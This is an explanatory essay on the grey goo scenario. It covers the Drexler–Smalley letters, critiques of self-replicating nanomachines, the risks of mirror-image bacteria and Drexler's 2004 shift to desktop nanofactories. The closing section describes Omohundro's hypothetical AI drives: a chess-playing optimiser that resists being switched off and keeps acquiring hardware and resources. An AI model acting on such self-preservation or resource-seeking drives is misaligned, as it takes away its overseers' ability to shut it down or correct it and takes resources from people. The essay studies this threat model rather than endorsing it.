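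Smalley thought this left two kinds of machine. A water-based machine would be a life form, with a long list of a life form's weaknesses, while one that worked without water would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Smalley overstated the need for water. Since the 1980s chemists have run enzymes in organic solvents that contain only traces of it. In a letter of June 2004, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But an enzyme in a solvent is still a soft protein that a cell made in water, so Smalley's question about where the tools would come from was still a good one.

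Drexler chose the dry machine. The nanofactory in his second letter has no enzymes, cells or roaming replicators. Heat and solvent bring molecules together by chance in a flask, but the nanofactory's conveyors and arms would let them meet only at chosen places, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The machine would also hold them in the best alignment while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose something else to build.

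Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. A reaction will happen, but usually not the one the designer wants. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as silent agreement that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Finally, he complained about public fear. He had read thirty essays by local school students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

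### What the letters settled

Drexler and Smalley agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a machine with a separate finger for each atom would not work, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry. They disagreed about how many reactions a dry machine could carry out reliably, and whether those reactions would be enough for it to copy itself. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong, but only experiments could have settled the question.

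Freitas and Merkle argued that the burden of proof lay on Smalley, because one feasible design is enough to show that something can be done, while a proof of impossibility must cover every design, including those nobody has thought of. This is a good argument against calling something impossible, but it gives no reason to expect success. They suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but neither had appeared by then. Their estimate used the 45 years between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator, a set of blocks built in 1957, and the first automatic one, made from Lego in 2002. They added 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had put together living amoebas from the parts of others, although they thought the schedule depended more on money than on technical difficulty.

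Even if Drexler had been entirely right, that would have done little to support the second premise, because he was defending an indoor factory that works on chosen chemicals. A replicator feeding outdoors would have to take in wet, dirty, mixed material while keeping water and air away from its own chemistry. This makes Smalley's choice between a wet machine and a dry one much harder to avoid than it is for Drexler's factory.

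*grey goo is unlikely*, a post by the chemistry blogger bhauth (2023), argues that placing carbon atoms on diamond requires a high vacuum because the intermediates are so reactive. A replicator that constantly passes material in and out could not maintain one, because its transporters would leak and pumping out the gas would take too much energy. If its interior were filled with water instead, it would need flexible molecules like enzymes to control its reactions. These shake so violently at normal temperatures that a rigid arm could not place anything accurately with them, so the arms would add nothing useful to what would otherwise be an ordinary cell.

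One reader asked what was wrong with published designs for diamond-building tips, which do not resemble enzymes and which researchers have simulated on computers. Another objected that the argument takes problems one at a time, when a designer might change several things at once. For example, a machine could run on electricity or mechanical power, which cross a vacuum boundary easily. These are fair criticisms of a claim about every possible design. But nobody in the discussion offered a design that solves all the problems together, and the second reader conceded that grey goo would probably copy itself more slowly than well-adapted living things.

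### Jones's case that life already does this well

Drexler had reasoned that if cells manage so much with soft materials and the accidents of evolution, engineers with better materials should do far better. In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in 2004, Jones argued that Drexler had misunderstood why cells are soft.

Engineering designs stop working when they shrink, for three reasons. Liquids behave as if they were much thicker. Physicists measure this with the Reynolds number,

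Re = ρvL / η

where ρ is the density of the liquid, v the speed of the object, L its size and η the viscosity of the liquid. For a person swimming in a pool it is over a million. For a bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre long, swimming 30 times its own length each second, it is about 0.00003, and the bacterium stops within less than the width of an atom when its motor stops. Water molecules also bombard a small object constantly, so that its parts bend and shake. This is Brownian motion. And surfaces attract each other so strongly that a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

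Cells use these conditions. Brownian motion moves their molecules around, and surface forces fold and assemble them. Jones concluded that billions of years of evolution had already optimised life for the nanoscale, and that people should stop worrying about grey goo because improving on life would be very hard. He thought Drexler's rigid machines contradicted no physical law, but that their supporters underestimated friction, sticking and shaking. He called their approach "the least likely to deliver results".

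Jones also said that building synthetic life better adapted to the Earth than natural life was unrealistic for the next twenty years, and that prediction has held. He was less sure whether it was possible in principle. He wrote that evolution may not always find the best solution, but that he would be very surprised if people could do better. Drexler's 1986 argument against this view is still somewhat persuasive, because evolution can't shut down a working cell to rebuild it on different principles.

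The argument has a larger gap. A newcomer can overrun the residents without being better designed than they are. About two dozen European rabbits released in Australia in 1859 had become hundreds of millions by the 1920s, largely because little there could keep their numbers down. Jones showed that a replicator would have trouble outperforming bacteria, but he did not consider one that did most things worse than bacteria and had no enemies.

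### Bacteria as free-range replicators

A bacterium does all five things on the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list. It moves, keeps its surroundings out, carries its own blueprint, breaks down food and builds a copy of itself. The fastest species double in about ten minutes in the laboratory. So replication in the wild is possible and can be fast, at least for soft, wet organisms with a limited diet.

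Bacteria have even transformed the planet. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to split water with sunlight, which gave them an almost unlimited supply of hydrogen, while other photosynthetic microbes relied on scarcer substances such as hydrogen sulphide. The waste product was oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. About 2.4 billion years ago, it began to build up in an atmosphere that had held almost none. Much of this resembles the grey goo story, in which a replicator gains access to an abundant raw material, multiplies and ruins the environment for others.

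Cyanobacteria changed the air far more slowly than grey goo is imagined to spread. Geologists disagree about when cyanobacteria first appeared, but many estimates put it hundreds of millions of years before oxygen began to rise. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago, some two billion years after the rise began. Even cells that doubled only once a day would match the mass of the biosphere within four months if nothing held them back, so slow reproduction does not explain the delay.

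Plants and plankton today release about 3 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of oxygen a year. The air holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, so they could produce that much in about 4,000 years if nothing used it up. But breathing and decay use up nearly all the oxygen they release, and on the early Earth, dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed much of the rest. This slowed the buildup of oxygen and gave life time to adjust. Some microbes survived in airless mud, while others evolved to burn their food with oxygen, as animals do. But cyanobacteria lived on water and sunlight and did not eat other organisms, so we cannot use their history to estimate how long a fast replicator would take to consume living matter.

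### What holds bacteria back

Bacteria outdoors rarely grow nearly as fast as they do in the laboratory, partly because of their diets. Each kind of food molecule needs enzymes that fit it. A cell that made enzymes for every food would waste protein on ones it seldom used, so many species specialise. Some get all their energy from ammonia. Few bacteria can break down much wood, because a tough substance called lignin binds its fibres. Certain fungi do most of the decomposing, and a fallen trunk can take decades to rot.

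Shortages of elements such as nitrogen, phosphorus and iron limit the growth of cells, and would also limit Freitas's replicators. bhauth points out that an iron shortage would limit a machine built mostly of iron far more than a cell, which needs only a little.

Predators and viruses remove much of the growth that does occur. By common estimates, viruses kill around a fifth of the bacteria in the ocean every day, and single-celled predators eat a similar number. Since the total stays roughly constant, most new cells only replace dead ones.

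Only some of these limits would apply to an artificial replicator. A shortage of any element it needed would still slow its growth, and a machine that ate everything would need tools for everything, which would make it larger and slower to copy. But no virus could infect a machine made of diamond, and no predator could digest it. If its death rate were low enough, it could grow much more slowly than bacteria and still spread. Scientists now worry about a living organism with the same advantage.

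### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as left and right hands do. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed. None exists, and none could evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

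If somebody made one, it would be a replicator unlike any that living things have met, and it might be able to live outdoors. It would be no better engineered than the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on, so Jones's argument gives no reason to think it would be safe.

Thirty-eight scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December, and in an accompanying technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group began by doubting that the risk was serious.

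The argument rests on the fact that living things recognise one another by molecular shape. To respond fully to an invader, the human immune system cuts up the invader's proteins and displays the fragments, which leads to antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues feared that it might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked. Mirror bacteria would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so they might infect a very wide range of species. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists know less about their defences.

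Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them either.

Food limits the growth of mirror bacteria. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for them, which The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes as a metabolic disadvantage. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues thought that many natural environments and possible hosts contained enough of these for common bacteria to grow. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might let mirror populations expand even though usable food was fairly scarce.

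Whether mirror bacteria would spread therefore depends on whether their birth rate or their death rate falls further below that of ordinary bacteria. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate. If mirror bacteria divided at 30 per cent of that rate and died at 10 per cent of it, their numbers would rise by about 20 per cent a day and double every three and a half days. If they divided at 5 per cent and still died at 10 per cent, they would die out. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate.

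Unlike grey goo, mirror bacteria would also have trouble digesting the organisms they killed, so they could not turn the biosphere into copies of themselves, but they might kill much of it. McCluskey had made the same distinction between killing and conversion when he criticized Freitas.

Adamala and colleagues doubted that defences would be enough. Designers could make the bacteria dependent on a substance that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might undo this safeguard, and somebody could remove it on purpose. Drugs, resistant crops and mirror viruses might protect some people and fields, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. Freitas had expected his defensive machines to reach every living cell, but the biologists considered only existing and foreseeable tools.

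### Doubts about the warning

Few critics defend making mirror bacteria. They mostly question whether anyone could do it and how bad the result would be. A UK government analysis says that creating mirror life would be "extremely difficult if even possible". Adamala and colleagues thought it was likely to be at least a decade away, and an article by two of them in Think Global Health gave an estimate of 10 to 30 years. Neither estimate depends on a new kind of chemistry, whereas Drexler's dry machines do.

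Reversed molecules might also make mirror bacteria worse at infecting hosts. Many disease-causing bacteria attach to molecules on the host's cells or inject proteins that take over the cells' machinery, and mirror versions of these tools would not fit. A Russian-language report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), attributes this point to British scientific advisers and says it is too strong to claim that a mirror bacterium would certainly destroy all life. The warning does not depend on those tools, since it supposes that the bacteria would enter through ordinary wounds and leaks. But it does depend on the immune system responding very poorly, and the evidence for that comes from separate mirror molecules rather than whole cells.

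When asked about mirror life in the discussion of the 2023 post, its author, bhauth, was not very worried. In bhauth's view, mirror bacteria would have no new abilities, would be no more efficient, and would only be "maybe harder for immune systems to deal with". That is true, but the argument for worrying about mirror bacteria rests entirely on their being harder to kill. bhauth also saw no scientific reason for the timing of the concern and guessed at political motives without giving evidence, but agreed that nobody should make mirror life because it has no real benefits.

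### Where policy stands in late 2026

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to fund such work and governments to consider controls on some of the technologies that would make it possible. They supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, because these last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs.

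Since then the argument has been mainly about which research to restrict. In September 2025 *Nature* published a commentary by the biochemist Ting Zhu on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, according to *Mirror Life* (2025). In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) contains the proceedings of an American workshop on the science and its risks.

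WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits of mirror life beyond scientific curiosity. It warned that only a few existing antibiotics would work against it, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

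Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case for acting early in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argued that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because there are few reliable ones and the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. They advised the United States to work openly with China, to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspected others of doing so, and to start on laws and treaties now because these take years. They considered secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and warned that working only with allies could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid.

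These are all recommendations, and none of the organisations that made them can forbid an experiment. Scientists and policy specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, a group with members from China, Europe, Africa and the United States is drafting proposals but has not yet published its report.

For now, the main safeguards against mirror organisms are technical difficulty and scientists' restraint. Ireland (2026) reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group was known to be trying to make one, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

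## Drexler's retreat: what he withdrew and what he kept

Someone able to build a machine that eats living matter would still need a reason to build it. In 1986 Drexler expected ordinary manufacturing to bring people close to such a machine. He thought assemblers would be useful only in enormous numbers and would reach those numbers by copying themselves, so industry would depend on self-replicators. By 2004 he had concluded that industry could do without them. He still thought physics allowed grey goo, but he no longer thought an accident could cause it, and he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious dangers.

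### How the scenario spread

*Omni*, an American magazine that mixed science with science fiction, brought grey goo to a mass readership in November 1986. For the next fourteen years the scenario interested mainly novelists and people who already followed nanotechnology, until Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* (2000). Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together, because the products of all three might copy themselves. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) summed up the contrast with older weapons: "guns don't breed other guns".

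Joy thought that defences would come too late. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he wrote, meaning that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Hughes judged that the proposal had little effect on policy but encouraged campaigners who already opposed the new technologies. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had investigated its safety.

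Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and attack people, introduced many more readers to the idea. At the end of April 2003 Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, and British tabloids put grey goo on their front pages. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) describes how scientists and industry supporters attacked him, when the public quarrel over genetically modified crops was still recent. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. Later that month the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in a report on nanotechnology that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

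By then most researchers who used the word "nanotechnology" were making fine particles, coatings and electronic components, which have nothing to do with replicators, so they had good reason to distance themselves from grey goo. Drexler complained that their efforts to do so had produced "false scientific denials" of the machines he did want to build.

### Exponential growth without self-replication

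On 9 June 2004 the journal *Nanotechnology* published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They wanted to keep the exponential growth that made assemblers attractive but remove their dangerous independence.

Phoenix and Drexler compared molecular manufacturing with a blacksmith's tools. A smith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set, which a second smith can use to make more. The number of workshops can keep doubling, but only while people bring iron and fuel and know what to make. They called such tools autoproductive, because the tools can duplicate themselves only with supplied materials and outside instructions. According to *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004), they chose the term to distinguish this controlled process from self-replication.

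A nanofactory would be autoproductive in the same way. Drexler had described one in *Nanosystems* in 1992. By Freitas and Merkle's account, it would take in a solution of small organic molecules, sort and orient them, and join them in ten stages, each using larger machines to assemble larger parts. After about an hour, it would produce an object weighing about one kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres.

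A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. About 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms working at once, each placing a million atoms a second, could place them all in an hour, whereas a single arm would need 1.6 trillion years. If each arm had 4 million atoms, like the one in Freitas's calculations, the arms would weigh about a gram altogether, not counting their bases, power supply and controls. They would easily fit in a machine the size of a desktop printer.

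Such a factory could also make another factory. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, had already worked through the power supply, radiation damage and assembly of a simpler version and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. If a one-kilogram factory made a copy every hour and every copy did the same, there would be about 17 million factories after a day, weighing 17,000 tonnes. This growth would be exponential, like that of the replicators in Drexler's bottle. But in the last hour people would have to deliver more than 8,000 tonnes of purified chemicals to over 8 million machines, and growth would stop as soon as they stopped delivering.

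### What the factory leaves out

Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory needs "no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". A free-range replicator would need at least the first two.

The simplest difference between a nanofactory and a runaway replicator is mobility. The factory sits on a desk, and its arms are fixed inside it. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release from the Institute of Physics, compares an arm taken out of the factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket, because the arm would do nothing without power or instructions.

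The instructions would stay outside the machinery too. A free-range replicator has to carry a complete plan of itself, as a cell carries its DNA, and pass a copy to each of its offspring, whereas a nanofactory receives commands from a computer. This is also why a nanofactory would not evolve, since natural selection needs small changes that offspring inherit. A misplaced part in one factory might cause defects in its products, but the error would not pass down a line of descendants, because each new factory would be built from the same external file.

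Digestion would be the hardest function to add. A nanofactory would need a few purified chemicals, whereas a free-range replicator would have to process whatever it landed on. University of Toronto Magazine told general readers later that year that a dandelion and a lion are chemically too different for one kind of machine to eat everything. This argument goes further than the claim that nobody needs such a machine, and it is less convincing. Bears and rats eat both plants and animals, and a replicator that could eat only plants would still have most of the world's biomass to eat.

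### Why fixed machines would work better

Leaving out these functions would make the machinery safer, and Phoenix and Drexler expected it to make the machinery better too. If so, even a manufacturer who cares nothing for safety would choose the factory.

The two arms of Freitas's smallest replicator account for only about 8 million of its 70 million atoms, or 11 per cent. The rest make up the computer, the shell, the chemical processing equipment and everything else the machine must carry to work independently. In a factory, one computer and one chemical plant could serve a vast number of arms. Each arm could also repeat a single operation on parts that always arrived in the same position, while a floating machine would have to find its workpiece and hold on to it.

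A swarm would also have difficulty building large objects. Unlike a system of conveyor belts, it would need trillions of separate machines to gather, coordinate where each one works, and then get out of the finished product.

Freitas and Merkle made the same argument about medicine, where people had most often imagined tiny roaming robots. A medical device that had to copy itself inside the patient would need to be larger and more complicated than one that only did its job. It would be better to make the devices in a factory, inject as many as the patient needed and remove them afterwards.

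One could still worry that researchers might have to start with small self-replicating machines before anyone had a good factory. Phoenix and Drexler replied that the early machines would be tools that could not operate by themselves. But not all of Drexler's colleagues expected to skip self-replicators. Drexler said in 2004 that they "aren't part of current development plans", yet in the same year Freitas and Merkle described a free-floating assembler, powered by sound, that would copy itself in a prepared liquid. Their machine could not work outdoors, so it does not pose the grey goo risk.

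### Why other weapons worried them more

Phoenix and Drexler did not conclude that molecular manufacturing was safe. They thought weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build and would attract more money. Phoenix said the real danger was the large-scale manufacture of such weapons "in unprecedented quantity, leading to an arms race or war", and that policymakers should treat runaway replication as a more distant issue.

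Their reasoning is consistent with the factory calculations, since an army that can make thousands of tonnes of equipment in a day does not need weapons that multiply in the field. Generals also want weapons that stop when ordered and spare their own side, and a replicator that eats every living thing does neither.

History only partly supports them. Hughes describes how the Soviet Union worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola as weapons, and secretly expanded the programme after signing a treaty against biological weapons. So a government was willing to invest heavily in weapons that copy themselves and are hard to control. But the Soviet scientists began with organisms that could already feed and reproduce. Anyone who wanted grey goo would have to invent both abilities for a machine, and could build a terrible weapon much sooner without them.

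### 1986 and 2004 side by side

| Question | Drexler in 1986 | Phoenix and Drexler in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Does molecular manufacturing need small self-replicating machines? | Yes, assemblers multiply by copying themselves | No, factories with fixed machinery are simpler and more efficient |
| Could an accident cause grey goo? | People "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" | No, only deliberate and difficult engineering could |
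| Does physics allow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Could somebody build it on purpose? | Yes | Yes, "with great difficulty and little incentive" |
| What should people do about it? | Use prepared materials and sealed laboratories, and build active shields | Prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine |
| What is the greater danger? | Governments' use of AI and nanotechnology took up more of the chapter than grey goo | Weapons and an arms race |

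Drexler gave up only the last of the four premises behind his 1986 warning, the claim that an accident could start the process. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had done the same in December 2003, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. Its staff wrote that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident, and rewrote Drexler's famous sentence so that it warned of criminal misuse instead. That is a strong claim about a technology that nobody has, but the argument behind it is good. A factory would have to gain a shell, a means of travel, a digestive system, a power source and an internal plan before it could become a runaway replicator, and no single mistake would give it all of these.

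The ban was the newest part of the proposal. Drexler's 1986 doubts about a worldwide ban on nanotechnology hardly apply to a ban on free-range replicators alone, because a country that obeyed it would give up only a machine no manufacturer wanted. Inspectors could also treat any attempt to build one as evidence of bad intent. But they would still have to discover the attempt, and a nanofactory that could make almost anything might make a replicator's parts in a locked room. A ban would therefore depend on control of the factories. Phoenix and Treder (2003) recognised this in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, and thought a nanofactory would pose no inherent danger provided it was under central control.

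### Earlier designs for safe replicators

Engineers had tried for years to make self-replicators safe before Drexler suggested doing without them. In one design, the broadcast architecture that Freitas favoured, machines depend on an outside signal. In another, the vitamin architecture, they depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, so an escaped machine can build copies only until its supply runs out.

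Either safeguard could fail if the machines evolved, as biologists feared with mirror bacteria. To prevent this, the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Freitas, Merkle and many others helped to draft in 1999 and 2000, recommend that any replicator carrying its own plan store it in encrypted form. In a living cell, an error in copying one letter of DNA usually has little or no effect, so slightly different descendants survive and selection can choose among them. The same error in a well-encrypted plan would turn the instructions into nonsense, so the copy would not work and selection would have no variants to choose among. Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether cells had ever evolved encryption to keep viruses from hijacking them.

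The guidelines also recommend machines with built-in termination dates and records that would let investigators trace a replicator's origin. Their first development principle already contains the main point of the 2004 ban: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Phoenix and Drexler added a reason why even replicators that met this principle were unnecessary.

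Compliance was voluntary. The drafters hoped insurers would offer discounts to companies that followed the rules, and that companies that refused would find it harder to get patents, technology and customers. Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Dyson thought the rules were "a bit too cautious" but would be easy to relax later.

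In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety, including self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. The Foresight guidelines had influenced the wording. The version that became law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible as a way of making materials and devices. In the resulting study, published in 2006, a National Research Council committee judged that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing would be.

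### What Drexler regretted

The best-known line from Drexler's retreat is "I wish I had never used the term 'grey goo'". It comes from Giles (2004), *Nanotech Takes Small Step Towards Burying 'Grey Goo'*, a news item that *Nature* published on 10 June, the day after the paper appeared. People who quote the remark alone can easily take it as an apology for the warning.

His own article in *Times Higher Education* eight days later, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), shows that he regretted the name and the picture that went with it. He wrote that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. In 1986 he had feared that readers excited by the prospect of curing cancer would ignore the dangers, so he had sketched a worst case. With hindsight he would have picked a less catchy term, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication",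 which he thought would have attracted less attention.

Drexler would also have talked about factories sooner, because he thought that readers who pictured a large machine that stayed on a desk like a printer would have been less likely to imagine swarms of nanobugs. By his account, researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating machines more than ten years earlier. This is true of his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, but most of the public had read about *Engines of Creation* instead.

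Journalists often reported more of a reversal than Drexler had made. He complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as saying both that nanotechnology was nothing to fear and that it might produce terrible weapons. The *University of Toronto Magazine* wrote that he had "consigned the 'grey goo' scenario to myth", but he had told Rincon that the scenario "is well within the realm of physical law". The title of the Institute of Physics press release may have added to the confusion, since the myth it referred to was that molecular manufacturing must use dangerous replicators.

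Four years later, Drexler (2008) went further in *No gooey nonsense*, a comment on a journal article. He called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. His complaint about films and novels in which ordinary nanoparticles come to life was fair. But the 1986 book does describe omnivorous replicators that destroy the biosphere in days, so the popular version did not grow out of "quite different" statements. His 2004 account matches the book better.

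### Whether "little incentive" covers malice

Phoenix and Drexler showed fairly convincingly that a manufacturer would have no use for a free-range replicator. Someone who wanted to destroy life would have a use for one, and the phrase "little incentive" allows for such people but doesn't indicate how many there might be.

Phoenix's own organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, named "irresponsible hobbyists" as a possible source of grey goo in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. Many people write computer viruses for no profit, and the Center thought that some of them might find self-replicating machines just as tempting. It doubted that the world could tolerate amateurs releasing many modified versions.

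How much malice matters depends on how many people could build the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person had a one-in-a-million chance each year of building and releasing one. With a hundred capable people, in a few government laboratories, there would be a release about once in ten thousand years on average. With a million capable people, there would be about one every year. A lack of motive therefore protects people only while the machine remains difficult to build. A manufacturer's lack of interest rules out only that manufacturer, and a single success by anyone else might be enough.

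Phoenix and Drexler also relied on the difficulty of designing a runaway replicator, and here they had a good case. A nanofactory would make parts cheap, but it would not supply a design for a machine that could gather its own materials and energy outdoors, and no one has produced one. But the difficulty might shrink in stages. A nanofactory that runs on acetylene, a simple compound of carbon and hydrogen, is harmless without its gas cylinders. Connected to equipment that made acetylene from water and the carbon dioxide in air, it would turn air into diamond. A version small enough to float, carrying its own plan and running on sunlight, would be close to the "gray dust" that Freitas described in 2000. Each step could look like a reasonable improvement, such as a way to reduce gas deliveries.

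This is one reason a definition of self-replication makes a poor safety rule. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares a factory that takes in acetylene with one that takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks. The first could build every part of its own copy, while the second would need someone else to supply the blocks, so by a strict definition only the first would replicate itself. But a criminal could make the same weapons with either, and neither could survive in a forest.

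Three years after Drexler's retreat, Hughes still thought that threats from the intentional or accidental release of destructive nanomachines "will eventually be real". Like Drexler and unlike Joy, he did not want to abandon the research. He pointed out that nobody had ever completely banned nuclear or biological technology, because each has peaceful uses. He proposed international inspectors with the power to enforce rules. Drexler's narrower ban avoids part of that problem, since a free-range replicator has no peaceful use.

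### Whether the retreat was public relations

In 2000, Hal Finney already suspected that public relations had something to do with the reassurances about grey goo. There are grounds for the same suspicion about Drexler's retreat in 2004. His Foresight Institute titled its announcement *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Campaigners were calling for a moratorium, and six months earlier Smalley had accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler said openly that he wanted to end a scare that had held back research.

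The technical argument, however, is older than the scare. Drexler had published his design for a desktop factory in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay, and Phoenix had published his own design in 2003. Phoenix and Drexler also chose a strange way to reassure the public, replacing a remote danger with warnings about weapons and war. Public relations probably explains the paper's timing and heavy publicity, but not its argument, which anyone can check.

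### How experts have judged the danger since

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answers for nanotechnology were:

| Outcome before 2100 | Nanotechnology weapons | Nanotechnology accident |
|---|---|---|
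| At least a million dead | 25 per cent | 5 per cent |
| At least a billion dead | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Human extinction | 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

The participants agreed with Phoenix and Drexler that weapons were the greater danger, by a factor of five to ten. They did not agree that accidents could be ruled out, since a one in 200 chance of extinction is high. But the survey was small and informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. The question about accidents also covered more than grey goo, and the one about weapons may have included replicators released on purpose.

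Drexler returned to the subject in a book, *Radical Abundance* (2013). The programmer John Walker reviewed it on his website, Fourmilab, and noticed how cautious Drexler had become. Drexler had given up the word "nanotechnology" to the researchers who made fine particles and now wrote about "atomically precise manufacturing". He thought the technology could transform the world economy, but he urged readers to "curb their enthusiasm". The dangers he discussed concerned national strategy and how rival countries' interests might change.

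In January 2015 Drexler discussed the risks of atomically precise manufacturing with Open Philanthropy, an American funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Open Philanthropy's notes (2015), he saw no risk of large-scale physical accidents from the technology and said that grey goo had nothing to do with factory machinery. He said people could use it to make dangerous products, but only intentionally. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the review that followed, found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible or when anyone might develop it.

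In the same conversation, Drexler explained how his two early books differed. In *Nanosystems*, he had tried to prove, conservatively, that a limited range of manufacturing systems was possible in principle. In *Engines of Creation*, the source of the omnivorous replicators, he had accepted a looser standard of proof. There he had considered what people might make with machines several steps beyond any they could then build, which would themselves have to be built with other machines.

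## From replicators to AI: the argument that an optimiser would consume everything

Drexler dropped the laboratory accident from his warning because nobody making useful products would have a reason to build a machine that lived off leaves and soil. Since 2007, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a machine could consume the Earth even if nobody designed it to feed on anything. It would need only a goal that more matter and energy always helped it reach, and enough ability to get them. An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. Resource runaway is the claim that an optimiser with a badly specified, open-ended goal would keep acquiring matter and energy until something outside stopped it.

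### The chess robot, the paperclips and Sable

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Nobody programs the robot to resist being switched off, but it cannot win games while off, so staying on serves its goal. Better hardware would improve its play, so acquiring it also serves the goal, and nothing in the goal counts against taking somebody else's. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them. The drives he listed include improving themselves, protecting their goals from change, protecting themselves from harm, acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

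An optimiser is driven to acquire resources because computing and acting both take space, time, matter and energy, and having more of these helps with almost any goal. Greater efficiency does little to restrain this drive, because if the robot learns to calculate twice as many moves with each kilogram of hardware, the next kilogram becomes twice as useful.

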